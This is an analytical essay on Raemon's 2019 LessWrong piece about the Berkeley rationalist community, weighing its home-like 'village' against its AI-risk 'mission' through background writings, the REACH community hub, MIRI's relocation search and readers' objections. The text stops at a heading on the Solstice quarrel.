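# Raemon's "The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission"

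## The Berkeley rationalist community and the dispute behind the essay

*The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* is an essay about the rationalist community in Berkeley, California. Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, published it in 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum for people who want to reason better. He thought people moved to Berkeley for two main reasons. Some wanted a home among like-minded people, which he called the village. Others wanted to help secure a good future for humanity, above all against the dangers of advanced AI, which he called the mission. By then, members had been arguing for about two years over whether one community could serve both purposes.

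Raemon has been a LessWrong organiser since 2011 and is on the team that runs the site. His first project was the Secular Solstice, a non-religious celebration at which rationalists sing together, and he later helped groups around the world hold their own. One of the earliest Solstices took place in a Brooklyn group house, as part of a larger gathering. He had therefore spent years on the social side of the community before he joined the argument, and he knew that some LessWrong readers had disliked even the singing.

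### How people worried about AI came to Berkeley

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. Readers came for his series of essays on evidence, probability and the predictable errors of human judgment, and many came to share his worry that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. Rationalists call this an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many rationalists also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good.

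The community's first organisation reached the San Francisco Bay Area before most of its members did. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, and later turned it towards the risks. The institute, now based in Berkeley, moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, according to the LessWrong wiki page *The SF Bay Area*. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, split off from it in 2012. Two effective altruist organisations also came to the region: GiveWell, which evaluates charities, in 2013, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, in 2016. The latter left for Britain in 2019. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* attributes the cluster to the effects of founders and funders. The early groups were there, and later ones had good reason to settle near them.

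In Raemon's account, some people noticed that almost nobody was working on the risk from AI and gathered in Berkeley to make progress on it. Others came later because their friends were there, or because they liked rationalists, without caring much about existential risk. In *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), a MIRI employee gave an example of what drew people there. Oliver Habryka moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and CFAR were there. He then befriended another rationalist, and without that friendship he would probably never have started LessWrong 2.0, the relaunch of LessWrong.

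CFAR's workshops also drew people in. In its 2017 impact report, summarised on LessWrong, CFAR found that having moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors that a participant's "expected impact" had increased. This is weak evidence that moving helped, because CFAR was assessing its own work and the participants most willing to move were probably already the most committed to the mission.

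### The community in 2019

When Raemon visited Berkeley in 2015, a friend who had moved there from New York told him that New York had felt like going to a "rationality club" once a week, while Berkeley felt like a small village of a couple of hundred people who bumped into each other on the way to the grocery store. By 2019 Raemon put the number at 300, with about 100 living within a half-hour walk of each other.

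*Location Discussion Takeaways* gives a rough estimate of 400 or more people for the whole Bay Area community before the pandemic. The writer counted about 30 rationalist group houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco, then assumed that five people lived in each and that half the community lived in such houses. The same calculation for Berkeley alone gives 300, which is Raemon's number. The organisers of the 2019 Winter Solstice also sold nearly 300 tickets, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

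Much of the social life happened inside the group houses, which was hard on newcomers. In *Reflections on Berkeley REACH* (2018), Sarah Spikes, a software developer who had lived in such houses since 2015, explained that hosts invited people they already knew and trusted. Spikes was the contact for new arrivals, and the best she could offer was to meet them so that she could vouch for them. They rarely accepted, and she generally never heard from them again. Many established members, including Spikes, also felt lonely, depressed or anxious, and people had been discussing this publicly since the winter solstice of 2014. A similar account of a Bay Area Solstice, reproduced on LessWrong, describes people who kept arriving on the promise of a community and found "a tiny number of well-connected people" whose time everyone wanted.

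In March 2018 Spikes opened the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub (REACH) on the ground floor of Event Horizon, a rationalist group house. The rooms had been a café and, before that, the office of MIRI and CFAR. She paid the first month's rent of $4,500 herself and spent about $1,000 on supplies. REACH offered coworking hours, two guest rooms and three to six events a week. Effective altruism meetups drew 10 to 25 people, and game days drew closer to 40. Spikes, commenting as stardust, later reported 909 signed-in visits by about 300 people between late April and the end of August 2018, and guessed that at most 80% of visits were recorded. Raemon thought about the same number of people lived in the entire village, though some of the visitors must have been travellers passing through.

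REACH attracted visitors more easily than money. According to Spikes, the Centre for Effective Altruism, where she had recently worked, turned down her grant application because her new group had no track record and no clear measure of success. A second funder also refused, partly because REACH was not yet a registered charity. Small monthly donations and guest-room income barely covered the rent, and then the landlord raised it to $6,000. Spikes signed a lease that ran to the end of August 2019, so REACH was still open when Raemon wrote. That same year, Open Philanthropy, a large funder, recommended a grant of about $2.1 million over two years to MIRI. A research institute costs more to run than a community space, but the gap suggests that large donors were more willing to fund the mission than the village.

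In *Humans need places*, Ben Hoffman (2018) asked readers to support REACH, and pointed out that if rationality or effective altruism were a religion, its members would have a church or temple to meet in. He also made a stronger claim, quoted by an organiser from Vancouver in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018), that anyone who has supported recruiting people into the community is morally obliged to give matching support to looking after them once they arrive. On this view, people pursuing the mission had a duty to the village, whereas a year earlier another member had proposed that the village and the mission should depend less on each other.

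### Constantin's case for separating the two

Sarah Constantin (2017) wrote in *The Craft is Not The Community* that she had learned to judge a company's culture by what it rewards and punishes, rather than by its stated values. By the same standard, she judged the Berkeley community's core value to be "unconditional tolerance of weirdos", which she meant as praise. She wanted to live and raise children in such a place, with shared houses, childcare by adults other than the parents, and help for people who were ill or destitute. Members had already set up several shared houses, had a serious plan for a *baugruppe* (a group of households that builds its own housing together), and had started on mutual aid and ways of settling disputes. Constantin lived on the same street as friends.

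She thought the community was doing badly, however, at projects aimed at the outside world. She argued that such a project has to reach some result, so the people running it must be able to turn others away for incompetence and expect results from those who stay. It therefore cannot promise anyone unconditional love, or a refuge when their life falls apart. She borrowed Robert Frost's line that home is the place that has to take you in. Tesla and MIT do not have to take anyone in, and she thought they would not work if they did.

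A home, by contrast, exists for the good of the particular people who live there, so making everyone feel welcome is a large part of the job. As she put it, you cannot "fire the community and get another". A community with several generations in it also cannot be a team of superstars, because nobody can exclude a neighbour's child for not being good enough. An organisation that tries to be both a home and an outward-facing project is under pressure both to keep a person and to let them go.

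She therefore wanted members to pursue outward-facing goals in small, focused teams, and to choose colleagues by their track record, wherever they lived. She was doing this herself at a drug development company that had nothing to do with rationalists. Several members had founded successful start-ups, almost none of which were "rationalist endeavors" with an all-rationalist staff. She applied the same rule to AI research, which needs the strongest computer scientists available, and to work on better judgment, which needs psychologists and economists. Recruiting mainly from one social circle doesn't help the research, and it does little for the circle, since skill at AI research does not make anyone better at babysitting or settling a quarrel between roommates. She still welcomed friendships and marriages between those who mainly built the community and those who mainly worked on outside goals.

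Constantin also offered a test for telling the two kinds of project apart. If a group produces no product or document that the wider world can use, it is a community institution, even if it is legally a charity or a company and its members talk of saving the world. She argued that people should judge such a group by whether it is good for its members. She aimed the test partly at charismatic movements, which she regarded as a form of entertainment, and partly at enjoyable discussions that people mistake for progress in psychology or philosophy.

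Constantin's conceptual argument is stronger than her empirical one. It is hard to deny that admitting people because they belong conflicts with admitting them because they are good at the job. But she gave very little evidence that the community was doing badly at outside work, and she named no failed projects. She also doubted that a close community makes its members more rational, recalling that rationalists score no better than other educated people on a standard test of cognitive bias. She then corrected herself, noting that LessWrong users in a 2012 survey had done significantly better on such questions than the participants in the original studies. That result still doesn't show that a close community makes people more rational. The survey covered users of a website, most of whom had probably never lived in Berkeley, and people who already reason well may be more likely to read LessWrong.

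### Mowshowitz's reply and the other background works

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger in New York, replied the same year. He was appalled by Constantin's description of Berkeley, which he accepted while cautioning that people living there could judge it better than he could. He argued that if the community really rewarded tolerance and pleasant living above all, it had lost its mission and was placing many of the people most able to improve the world in a culture that would teach them to stop trying. Constantin thought the community was a good home and should stop presenting itself as a place for serious work. Mowshowitz wanted a home too, but one where saving the world remained the most honoured thing a person could attempt and where members held each other to rationalist standards. He saw moving the serious work elsewhere as a last resort.

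He later added that Berkeley was damaging rationalist groups in other cities by taking their best members. *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* collects examples. Mowshowitz reported that the New York group had collapsed for years after most of its leading members left. Seattle lost at least half a dozen people, including organisers, in under two years, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for more than a year. Immigration rules made it difficult to move from Vancouver, and those who stayed became discouraged. These accounts are one organiser's impressions and other people's recollections. Most of the groups recovered. One commenter replied that the thriving Berkeley which people in Vancouver envied existed only at CFAR workshops.

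Raemon had joined the discussion early, in a comment on Constantin's essay. He was driving across the country to move to Berkeley at the time, because trying to save the world had felt normal to him when he visited. He also wanted people to be able to work on something that would merely make the home nicer, without getting hints that they had chosen wrongly.

Raemon began his own essay two years later by listing five earlier works as background. Constantin's essay and Mowshowitz's reply are two of them. Project Hufflepuff, named after the Harry Potter house known for loyalty and hard work, was Raemon's effort to make the community more helpful and dependable. A meeting he ran for it in 2017 led to the committee for welcoming newcomers that Spikes joined. *The Archipelago Model of Community Standards* proposes that people form many overlapping groups, each with its own norms, instead of fighting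 over one set for everyone. The *Dragon Army Retrospective* looks back on an experiment in which rationalists lived together under an unusually demanding shared discipline.

In a comment, Raemon named Constantin's essay as a major prompt for writing his own. He had the impression that she had not come across outward-facing rationalist projects that seemed valuable, and he found it strange that her circle of acquaintances had left her with that experience. He himself did run into organisations "trying to make real world results happen". The village he had known helped people prepare for the mission but was not itself the mission. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Raemon said only that these organisations were trying for results and did not say they had succeeded. The two may also have differed over what counts as a community project. Constantin knew of members' successful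 companies, but she did not credit them to the community, because they hired from everywhere. Neither she nor Raemon named the outward-facing community projects they had in mind.

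## What the essay argues

Raemon agreed with Constantin that a home and an outward-facing project need different things, but he did not want to separate them as far as she did. He thought people could more easily improve each by considering it separately, but also that this particular village would not work without the mission. He spent much of the essay trying to reconcile these views. He called it a "braindump", meant to bring people who wanted to help with community-building up to speed before they talked to him, and its argument is looser than any summary makes it seem.

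### Two purposes with different requirements

Raemon defined the mission broadly, as making sure that everyone can flourish. It includes relieving suffering, repairing broken systems, understanding things deeply for their own sake, and working out how to think about people who do not exist yet. The Berkeley community formed around one part of it, risk from AI. He considered the work commendable rather than obligatory. In his view, anyone who gives 10% of their income to effective charity has joined the mission and can stop worrying about doing enough. He also had no complaint about people who gave 1% of what remained after necessities, or who gave nothing and concentrated on their own lives, since their flourishing counts too.

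Like Constantin, Raemon thought that the people who run the mission's projects must be able to turn away others who want to work on it full time. They may also have to tell an early member that standards have risen, or tell a well-meaning team that its project does more harm than good. Raemon concluded that the mission cannot offer psychological safety. He admitted that this also hurts the mission, because people need some security to get things done.

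The village exists to look after the people in it, who are at different points in their lives and need different things. Raemon thought that over the previous ten years people had built serious infrastructure for the mission but made much less deliberate effort to build a home. Those working on the mission got just enough companionship from it that the lack of a proper home was never their most urgent problem.

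Raemon also used "village" in a second sense, for a level of organisation above a small community, which is itself larger than a group of friends. Such a village is big enough for people to form small communities that suit them closely. It also gives them a feeling, which he said he could not really explain, that something powerful has their back. In the comments he regretted using the same word for a structure that puts "being human" ahead of impact and for one with 150 or more people. The ambiguity matters because some of his arguments, such as the one against moving away, depend on size, while others depend on whose needs come first.

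### Why the village depends on the mission

Raemon argues that older villages held together because their members shared a place, families, a history and an economy. (One reader objected that most settlements in history did not last.) Those ties no longer bind people automatically, so a modern village needs something else to form around. Raemon had seen atheists try several times to build one and fail. The groups did not select for any particular kind of person, so members did not get along especially well. They also had no shared story to give them common aspirations, and their activities were not very interesting. People in Berkeley, by contrast, had a shared story about humanity's future and their own part in it.

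The evidence here is one man's recollection, and the essay does not name the groups. In the comments, Raemon mentioned the New York branch of Sunday Assembly, a network of congregations for people without religious belief. Former Christians there told him their old churches had been much better at looking after people, which was why many of them continued to spend time in religious communities.

Figures for the whole network partly support him. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Sunday Assembly Timeline*, monthly attendance fell from about 5,000 in 2016 to about 3,500 in 2018, and the number of chapters fell from 70 to about 40 over roughly three years. A commentator in UnHerd (2019) passed on an explanation similar to Raemon's, that many congregations were split between people who wanted the experience of worship without God and people who wanted to campaign against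 religion. The commentator, a Christian, doubted that this split was fatal. A network with about 40 surviving chapters is also hard to call a plain failure. In Purdue University's *Church without God*, a sociologist who spent ten years studying nonreligious communities argues that secular congregations fill a need for some Americans.

Raemon's examples support the claim that a village needs something in particular to hold it together, but not the stronger claim that it needs a mission. He gave several reasons for the failures of atheist congregations, and any of them might be enough, so the failures would not show that a mission is necessary even if every congregation had closed. He also named other villages that excited him: the community around filk (folk music by science fiction fans), the one around "authentic relating", which teaches people to connect more openly, and some dance communities.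 Each is built around an activity and attracts a certain kind of person, but none is trying to save the world. He seems to have accepted the weaker claim, since he wrote that there are many ways to build a village without any particular mission. The stronger claim is about Berkeley, where people had gathered around the mission and would have to replace it.

Raemon also had a more practical reason. A village needs money and help, and he expected its builders to get much more of both if their plans fitted the mission. REACH's difficulty finding funders suggests he was right about the money.

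Raemon conceded in a parenthesis that, because of this dependence, anyone who thinks the mission is fake, or in danger of becoming fake, should think the village correspondingly weaker. A research programme can fail, or an organisation can gradually stop seriously pursuing its goal. The people whose work had failed would then need their friends most, just as the mission that had brought those friends together was losing its force. Raemon wanted people to value the village for its own sake, but he offered no plan for sustaining it if the mission faltered.

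### Why it should not be a recruiting ground

Raemon explicitly ranked the mission above the village. He thought giving people access to good villages was one of the mission's main purposes, so the village is partly an early example of what the mission is for. He also supported building social spaces around the mission, which his colleague Habryka preferred to picture as a university. But he argued that if people have to justify every dinner by its effect on existential risk, they will end up with an impoverished home.

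Raemon also argued that the village helps the mission. It takes years to find out whether one is suited to the mission's work, and a nearby village gives people somewhere to spend those years. This works only if they can conclude that the mission is not for them without having wasted the time. If three years in Berkeley benefit only those who end up in a mission job, somebody who has spent them there has a strong motive to believe that he is suited to the work, whether or not he is, and the organisations get worse recruits. If he has made close friends and learned useful skills, he can more easily be honest with himself. Raemon explicitly wanted to avoid any pressure towards self-deception.

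### One status ladder or two

Raemon thought the Berkeley community had a confusing status ladder, the shared ranking by which members judge their own and each other's standing. Newcomers had no clear boundaries to show them who was welcome where, only some vague cues about where to go, a few of them misleading. Most people would assume there was a single ladder, with a stranger who has no friends or skills at the bottom and, at the top, people who regularly meet billionaires and make decisions that might shape the far future.

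He thought this did harm in several ways. Someone who would feel secure in an ordinary town compares himself with neighbours who know Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and a major funder of effective altruism, and feels like a failure. People who do not want to climb live among people who do and who are always busy, but close friendships need idle time and some confidence that there will be more of it. The people who would be best at running the village soon go to work for mission organisations.

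He proposed that people recognise at least two status ladders, so that a person could rank highly in the village on the village's own terms. He also thought most people working on the mission should help maintain the village, which he called "paying taxes".

In an invented example, Dana runs a weekly dinner for 40 people and a monthly class on making better predictions. An AI safety organisation that has spent six months looking for an operations manager offers her the job. If she accepts, she gains a salary, the organisation gains someone who notices what needs doing, and its researchers no longer have to spend hours on leases and payroll. The village loses the dinners, which were the easiest way for newcomers to meet people. The organisation also loses out, because its staff made friends at those dinners and it found two of its recruits there.

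With a single ladder, everyone congratulates Dana on her promotion and nobody thinks to ask who will take over the dinners. The next organiser learns that running them is what people do before they get a real job. With two ladders, she could turn the offer down without losing status. If she accepted, her friends would expect her to train a successor, and her employer might pay for the food during the handover.

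But a second ladder would not give Dana a salary for running dinners or produce another person like her. If she stays, the organisation goes without a manager, which Raemon would rank as the greater loss. He wrote that it is regrettable when an able person has no time for the village, but that it would be more regrettable if that person did not help with the mission. People also can't create status by announcing it. As long as the most admired members believe that the mission matters more, village work will seem to carry less status. Raemon said that a lot of the problem could not be fixed.

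### Are competent people rare?

This pessimism rests on a premise that Raemon repeated throughout the essay, that competent people are rare and the world is big. He gave a fuller version in the discussion under Hoffman's essay *Towards optimal play as Villager in a mixed game*. Hoffman took the word "villager" from the party game Werewolf, in which most players are villagers trying to work out which of the others are secretly werewolves. He used it to mean someone who makes things clearer for the group instead of competing for position, which is unrelated to Raemon's village.

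Raemon's comment describes a king with 5 districts and 20 competent managers who trust each other. The king could put four managers in each district, and all five would run well. He could also leave one in each and send the other 15 to take over 15 more districts. Every district would then be worse run, but the kingdom would be stronger, and a king who declined to expand would eventually lose to one who did. This model implies that most places will normally be short of competent people, even when the leaders mean well. In Berkeley, it would mean that ambitious organisations keep taking the village's best organisers. Raemon said he was less than 50% confident in any of these claims.

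Other participants in the discussion of *Towards optimal play as Villager in a mixed game* criticized the model on different grounds. One argued that the scarcity comes from policy and history. In this commenter's view, since the Second World War large American companies have been able to use the state to protect themselves from rivals, which rewards size. In the northern states before the Civil War, by contrast, most people were good enough at something to get by, and little business was done on a large scale. Another participant replied that what worked then may not be available now.

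Another commenter said that competence is limited but rarely what holds an organisation back. Large organisations have many managers because specialists in different departments depend on each other's work, so adding one brilliant person to one department does not help much. Raemon changed his mind slightly about the kingdom comparison but kept the premise that a company opening a legal department or a shop in a new city still needs somebody able and trustworthy to run it.

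The objection that matters most for the village was that a king who sends all his best people abroad gets less from the land he already holds, and may lose control of it. A later comment revised the example to suggest two competent managers per district instead of one, because a kingdom that jumps from 5 districts to 20 will probably overextend itself. In Berkeley, that would mean mission organisations leaving some able organisers where they are, for the sake of the mission.

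Nobody in the discussion offered measurements, so the premise remains a plausible impression. It also fits some work better than other work. Founding a lasting institution may well take rare ability, but greeting strangers and taking out the rubbish do not, and Raemon recommends many tasks like these. The village's shortage of capable people might therefore be less severe than he feared, if members respected the ordinary jobs enough to keep doing them.

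### What a good village provides, and its fences

Raemon's first criterion for a good village is that people run into each other often, with little at stake, until some of them become close friends. A good village also helps its members raise children and develop emotional, physical, intellectual and marketable skills. It has ways to reward good behavior and deal with bad behavior. Members don't have to hide parts of themselves, and the village has enough spare capacity to occasionally rescue someone in a bad situation. Ideally, it feels safe and like home.

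Raemon also wanted the village to expect more of its members over time, but he noticed that this conflicts with feeling safe. He proposed setting the basic requirements low enough that someone could meet them during a long illness or depression, and letting people who put in more get more out. Berkeley fell short by his criteria. He wrote that the community often did not support people when they needed it, though it aspired to.

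Raemon argued that the village needs a fence, meaning some way to decide who belongs, because it has a duty to take care of its members and too few resources to take care of everybody. People drawn to the village tend to want to welcome everyone, and he thought a village run that way would be overwhelmed by its obligations. He also wanted the fence to require some sacrifice, because that shows others who is committed. For instance, if someone stays to clean up after every event, the others can reasonably expect help from that person later.

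The conclusion follows, but it leaves open where the fence should be. Raemon did say that this village should rest on truthseeking, which means trying to hold accurate beliefs and changing them when the evidence changes. He most wanted a community where truth, impact and being human overlap, though he was not sure he could justify that preference. Berkeley already had a fence of sorts, since group houses mostly invited people they knew, so the question was whether members would choose one openly.

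### Why 300 people could not simply move somewhere cheaper

Berkeley is expensive, and people often suggested leaving. Raemon replied that the village's shared story is compelling only if the mission is real, and that people who are serious about the mission have to make real sacrifices. One of these is living near Silicon Valley's billionaires, both for their money and to maintain trust and agreement with them. The large organisations need to be near the funders, the small organisations near the large ones, and anyone hoping to work for either needs to be nearby too. Everyone else came for the energy this produced, which they would not find in a random cheap town.

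Raemon made an exception for small groups of friends who cared little about either the village or the mission. He recommended that they leave Berkeley together, since some things about it were actively bad for people. He also thought a village could exist elsewhere, with or without a mission, if someone planned it properly. He thought the EA Hotel, a low-cost residence in England for people doing effective altruist work, had a decent chance of becoming an affordable hub, but only after its backers had put in thousands of dollars and years of effort.

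*The rationalist community's location problem*, which a MIRI employee wrote in September 2020 before writing *Location Discussion Takeaways*, said that there would never be a better chance to relocate, because work had gone remote in the pandemic and most of the rationalist houses the writer knew had moved or dissolved. But people still didn't agree on where to go, and suggestions over the years had ranged from Prague to a private island. One commenter cited the Free State Project as a precedent. In that project, libertarians signed an agreement to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed. It reached that number, though signing is much easier than moving.

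The same writer and some housemates then went through every rationalist they knew and could think of five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. *Location Discussion Takeaways* recommends staying in the Bay Area, even though its writer disliked living there more than most and would have preferred Oxford. One of its reasons fits Raemon's concern about wasted years. Anyone who left MIRI in a remote town with nothing else for rationalists would have to leave their friends too, while in the Bay Area they could take a programming job and stay.

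MIRI kept looking for a quiet campus where researchers could think clearly. By May 2021 it expected to move, and hundreds of hours of searching had produced two favourites, Bellingham in Washington State and Peekskill in New York. In June it decided to stay, according to an update to *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*. This was mainly because it had become less sure of its strategy and did not want to pay for a move based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. It was also concerned about Bellingham's isolation and Lyme disease in Peekskill.

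These events support Raemon's conclusion better than they support his reasons. Moving hundreds of people proved as difficult as he expected, even when many of them had already left their houses. But one of the community's central organisations had seriously considered moving far from the billionaires, and it did not mention the billionaires when it dropped the plan. Not all the important work required living in Berkeley, either. A commenter on *Location Discussion Takeaways* recalled laying the groundwork for reviving LessWrong while living in Austin, Texas. The commenter thought that concentrating people in one place helps organisations get work done, and that having groups in many cities helps them recruit.

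### What Raemon asked people to do

His practical advice is first to keep about 30% of one's time and energy free, because people without spare capacity will need help in an emergency instead of being able to give it. He later found that figure unclear, and in *My slack budget* (2020) he replaced it with the rule of thumb that people should be able to absorb three surprise problems in a week without using up their reserves. He had just had a week with four. In a later review of that post, he called the number debatable and said he had spent the past year at the edge of his own budget, often overwhelmed. Recovering took him months and meant giving up some important things.

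Most of the small contributions Raemon suggested are ordinary good manners, such as guests taking out the rubbish and introducing people to each other. Someone with a bit more energy can help run an event, or throw a party and invite a few people they don't know well. He recommended keeping enough room at home to put someone up for a week, and contributing money, though not much for anyone with less than $10,000 in the bank. He especially wanted events that taught a skill. He wrote that some people had come to Berkeley for rationality and found that most events felt like "glorified speed-dating".

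Raemon argues that larger projects need people who will stay. He wanted one or two more places like REACH, in other neighbourhoods and with a different feel. He also wanted someone who knew the local doctors, therapists and housing well enough to guide others through the bureaucracy. He offered serious help to anyone willing to commit at least two years, and advised them to train a replacement as they worked. He gave the same advice to organisers in other cities who were thinking of moving to Berkeley. He did not recommend moving for the sake of the village, because it still struggled to take care of the people it had.

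Raemon also worried about how such projects start. An organiser would begin one and hope that villagers and funders would follow. With so few projects to choose from, funders felt some pressure to support whatever existed without checking whether it was good. Later they had to either stop funding something people relied on or keep paying for something mediocre or even harmful. Raemon therefore advised organisers to find several people they trusted, with different points of view, and to be ready to change or abandon a project on their advice. He advised against trying to answer to "the public", because organisers could then defend only decisions that they could explain in about five words.

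He took this from Habryka, who argued in *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* (2019) that people who answer to a larger audience have to act on simpler principles, because someone will always misunderstand complicated ones. An organisation that answers to everybody starts to say less, people misunderstand it more, and eventually it speaks only through a press office. If it has too few judges, or judges who think too much alike, nobody notices its mistakes. Habryka preferred a small, trusted group that looks closely, ideally in a way that outsiders can also follow, as auditors and charity boards sometimes do. Raemon leaves out the part about outsiders. This is a serious omission for a village, because an organiser who picks the judges privately can pick lenient ones, and the people who depend on the project may never learn what the judges thought of it.

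## Readers' objections and Raemon's replies

Raemon had advised organisers to seek criticism from people with different points of view, and he received plenty of it in the comments on *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*. Most of the critics also wanted a better home but disagreed with him about what it should be based on. A few doubted that Berkeley could have one.

### When the mission also provides the home

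One commenter, writing on Facebook before reading the whole essay, was wary of any village centred on the mission. People who earn their living from the mission come to feel that it must be good because it supports them, and they take an attack on it as an attack on their income. If the mission also provides their home, a threat to either feels like a threat to both. The commenter thought that only someone with unusual training in introspection or letting go of things could avoid this, and suspected that fewer than ten people in the community qualified.

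Suppose a researcher starts to suspect that her institute's work does nothing to reduce the risk from AI. If she is right, she and the colleagues she lives with should probably leave. Even an honest person could put off looking into it. Raemon had already worried that newcomers would deceive themselves about whether they were suited to the mission. This objection also applies to people who have been good at their jobs for years.

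Raemon called it the strongest argument he could see for having a village that is not centred on the mission, but he wasn't sure it persuaded him, because a village has to form around something and its members will become too attached to whatever that is. His best guess was that the village should centre on truthseeking, and the mission on truthseeking and impact. Villagers who reasoned badly would feel some pressure to improve, perhaps more if their ideas were taking up a lot of the community's attention. Nobody would press them to support the mission, but he wanted them to feel a little pressure to think about it and form an opinion.

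He also wanted more organisations to compete with each other. If only one organisation teaches rationality, people easily confuse three things: whether the teaching is worthwhile, whether that organisation does it well, and whether they are good people for supporting it.

Another commenter doubted that truthseeking was a safe choice, and quoted *Coalitional Instincts* (2017), a short essay by John Tooby, an anthropologist who helped found evolutionary psychology. Tooby argued that people evolved to form coalitions because groups beat individuals in a fight, and that members show loyalty partly through what they say they believe. A strange belief shows loyalty better than a plain truth, which any honest person might say. Members of a party united by belief in the supernatural can therefore change their minds about economics without seeming disloyal. But if scientific claims unite a group,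 a member who questions them on good evidence risks losing friends, job offers and a cherished identity. Tooby concluded that it is "disastrous" to form coalitions around factual questions.

The commenter who quoted this took a slightly weaker position, saying that in the communities that seemed to manage it, people showed their allegiance to rationality through their behavior rather than by swearing it. For instance, they tried to find out what would change the other person's mind. Raemon replied that this was roughly what he had meant. A third participant pointed out that people can fake this too. They might compete to make a fuss over tiny pieces of evidence, so that anyone who shrugs when a probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.0000011 looks closed-minded.

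Tooby's essay is brief and reports no experiments, so its account of the danger is a hypothesis. If he is right, a village built on the mission is at greater risk than one built on truthseeking, because whether advanced AI threatens humanity is a factual question and new evidence keeps arriving. In a village that values changing one's mind, doubters can at least appeal to that value. Raemon's proposal therefore reduces the problem, but pressure to have an opinion about the mission can easily become pressure to have the accepted one.

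The original objector then narrowed the complaint to a village made up only of people who work directly on the mission. The objector tentatively thought that a village might be good if it had those people at its core and also included friends, family and neighbours who support them and each other. Raemon agreed that the village had to be at least that broad. He suggested using "mission community" for a separate, less public circle where people doing the work could meet, with occasional open events for those who wanted to join them.

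A commenter defended the broader version on practical grounds, since most people eventually have children and then have less time for the mission. A village keeps them close enough to give advice and help part-time. Without one, the mission loses their knowledge and needs more pressure to recruit and keep people, which may drive more of them away. The commenter added that a village without children should be called a hotel or a campus. Raemon generally agreed, but expected that serious mission work would usually be a full-time job and that the organisations most like start-ups would be hard on parents.

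The compromise doesn't fully answer the first objection. A researcher's neighbours may have nothing to do with AI, but her salary, her closest friends and her sense of purpose can all still depend on the mission. Another way to earn a living without moving away would help her most.

Another comment shows how hard the problem would be to detect. The commenter listed several theories of what the community and the mission do for each other. In the one the commenter liked, and took to be Raemon's, the community looks after people's basic needs and shields them from outside demands so that they can think. In a much less flattering one, the community does just enough work on the mission to look convincing, because people would leave if it admitted that it didn't care. The commenter did not suggest a way to tell which theory was true. Members who feared losing their home in the community would have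 a motive to believe the flattering one even if it were false.

### Were older villages really held together automatically?

One commenter supported Raemon's call to action but thought his picture of closely bound older villages reflected survivorship bias. The commenter argued that most settlements were short-lived and existed to extract one resource or serve one purpose, as mining towns and garrisons did. In the commenter's view, the bonds Raemon admired belonged to the few places that had solved, at least for a time, the problem rationalists were now facing.

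The commenter thought that lasting villages had at least three advantages. Their people did several kinds of work, while Berkeley's rationalists depended mainly on the technology industry and the mission. Their families intermarried a great deal. Polyamory, common among rationalists, might be a quick substitute, but the commenter doubted that it could last for generations. They were also not constantly under siege. Intellectuals have usually got that security from rich patrons or governments, and Berkeley was doing well because it had such patrons. The commenter dismissed culture as a cause because it mostly adapts to political and material circumstances. If so, the shared story that Raemon relied on would not hold a village together for long once the money or the jobs had gone.

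Raemon accepted that survivorship bias could be at work, but replied that meeting people's needs now differs somewhat from lasting, and that a university is stable in a different way from a village. He then described experiences that had shaped his view. A friend who had served on a submarine, where one person's mistake could kill everyone, described the closest bonds he had ever felt. Actors, soldiers and small teams running events had told Raemon similar things. Raemon had felt unusually well after days of volunteering in parks and gardens, and was sad to realise he wouldn't keep it up. He had also heard that a monastery called MAPLE, where some rationalists had stayed, seemed to make people more dependable.

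These anecdotes are decent evidence that people grow close when they work together and depend on each other. As Raemon noted, the submarine example also counts a little against the idea that trust requires many occupations. But none of the anecdotes is about a group that lasted for generations, which is what the commenter had asked about. They may also have the same bias, since people are more likely to tell stories about crews that grew close than about crews that didn't.

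The commenter offered no figures either, and cited only two books. Still, the point about livelihoods is useful because it is also relevant to entanglement. If more villagers earned their living outside AI safety, a failed research programme would leave fewer of them without an income, and people would find it easier to say that it was failing.

### Whether Berkeley attracted the wrong people

Qiaochu, a commenter with some experience of Berkeley, had mostly given up on it as a possible village. He thought the people who came were mostly "selected for being bad at villaging", and that recent bad events in the community resulted from this. He also thought the community had a harmful, deep-seated problem related to how the mission affected people's psychology, and he wasn't hopeful about even showing this clearly to half the community.

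Qiaochu had set out his reasons that February in a 20-page document, which he shared privately and did not plan to publish. Several people asked to see it, including an organiser who was trying to build up a group in Denver and wanted to know what could go wrong. Qiaochu later said the response had been fairly positive and he was more inclined to write a public version, but made no promises.

Raemon replied that the dynamics were real and important, but he did not think they applied to everyone, and they felt less relevant to him personally. He suspected a case of competing access needs, in which conditions that help one person make life harder for another. He thought it made sense to save a fuller answer until the conversation could be more public.

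Readers of the thread could not check Qiaochu's claims without the document, and his comment describes no particular case. His two explanations call for different remedies. If the mission harms people who would otherwise make good neighbours, putting some distance between it and the village should help. Distance will do little if Berkeley mainly attracts people who are bad at living together, and the village would then have to recruit differently or teach people how to live together. Raemon's own experience can't settle the matter, because his job on the mission side and his years of practice at bringing people together made him one of the people least likely to suffer from the arrangement.

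One commenter offered a milder explanation, comparing Berkeley to a beach with a very good taco truck. On an empty beach, anyone can be the one who brings food. Once the truck is there, nobody needs a cool box of snacks, and taking over a licensed truck is a much bigger commitment. On this view, people in Berkeley may be capable of helping but find that the easy jobs are gone.

Years later, after the pandemic, someone who had brought the snacks replied. At first people were delighted, and gladly handed over money without asking for receipts. But at a monthly event where this commenter paid for the food, the thanks fell off within about six months, even though the food was getting better. The commenter kept going because the organiser appreciated the work. This is one person's experience, but it fits Raemon's worry about status, since there was still useful work to do and people soon stopped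 noticing who did it.

### The quarrel over the Solstice

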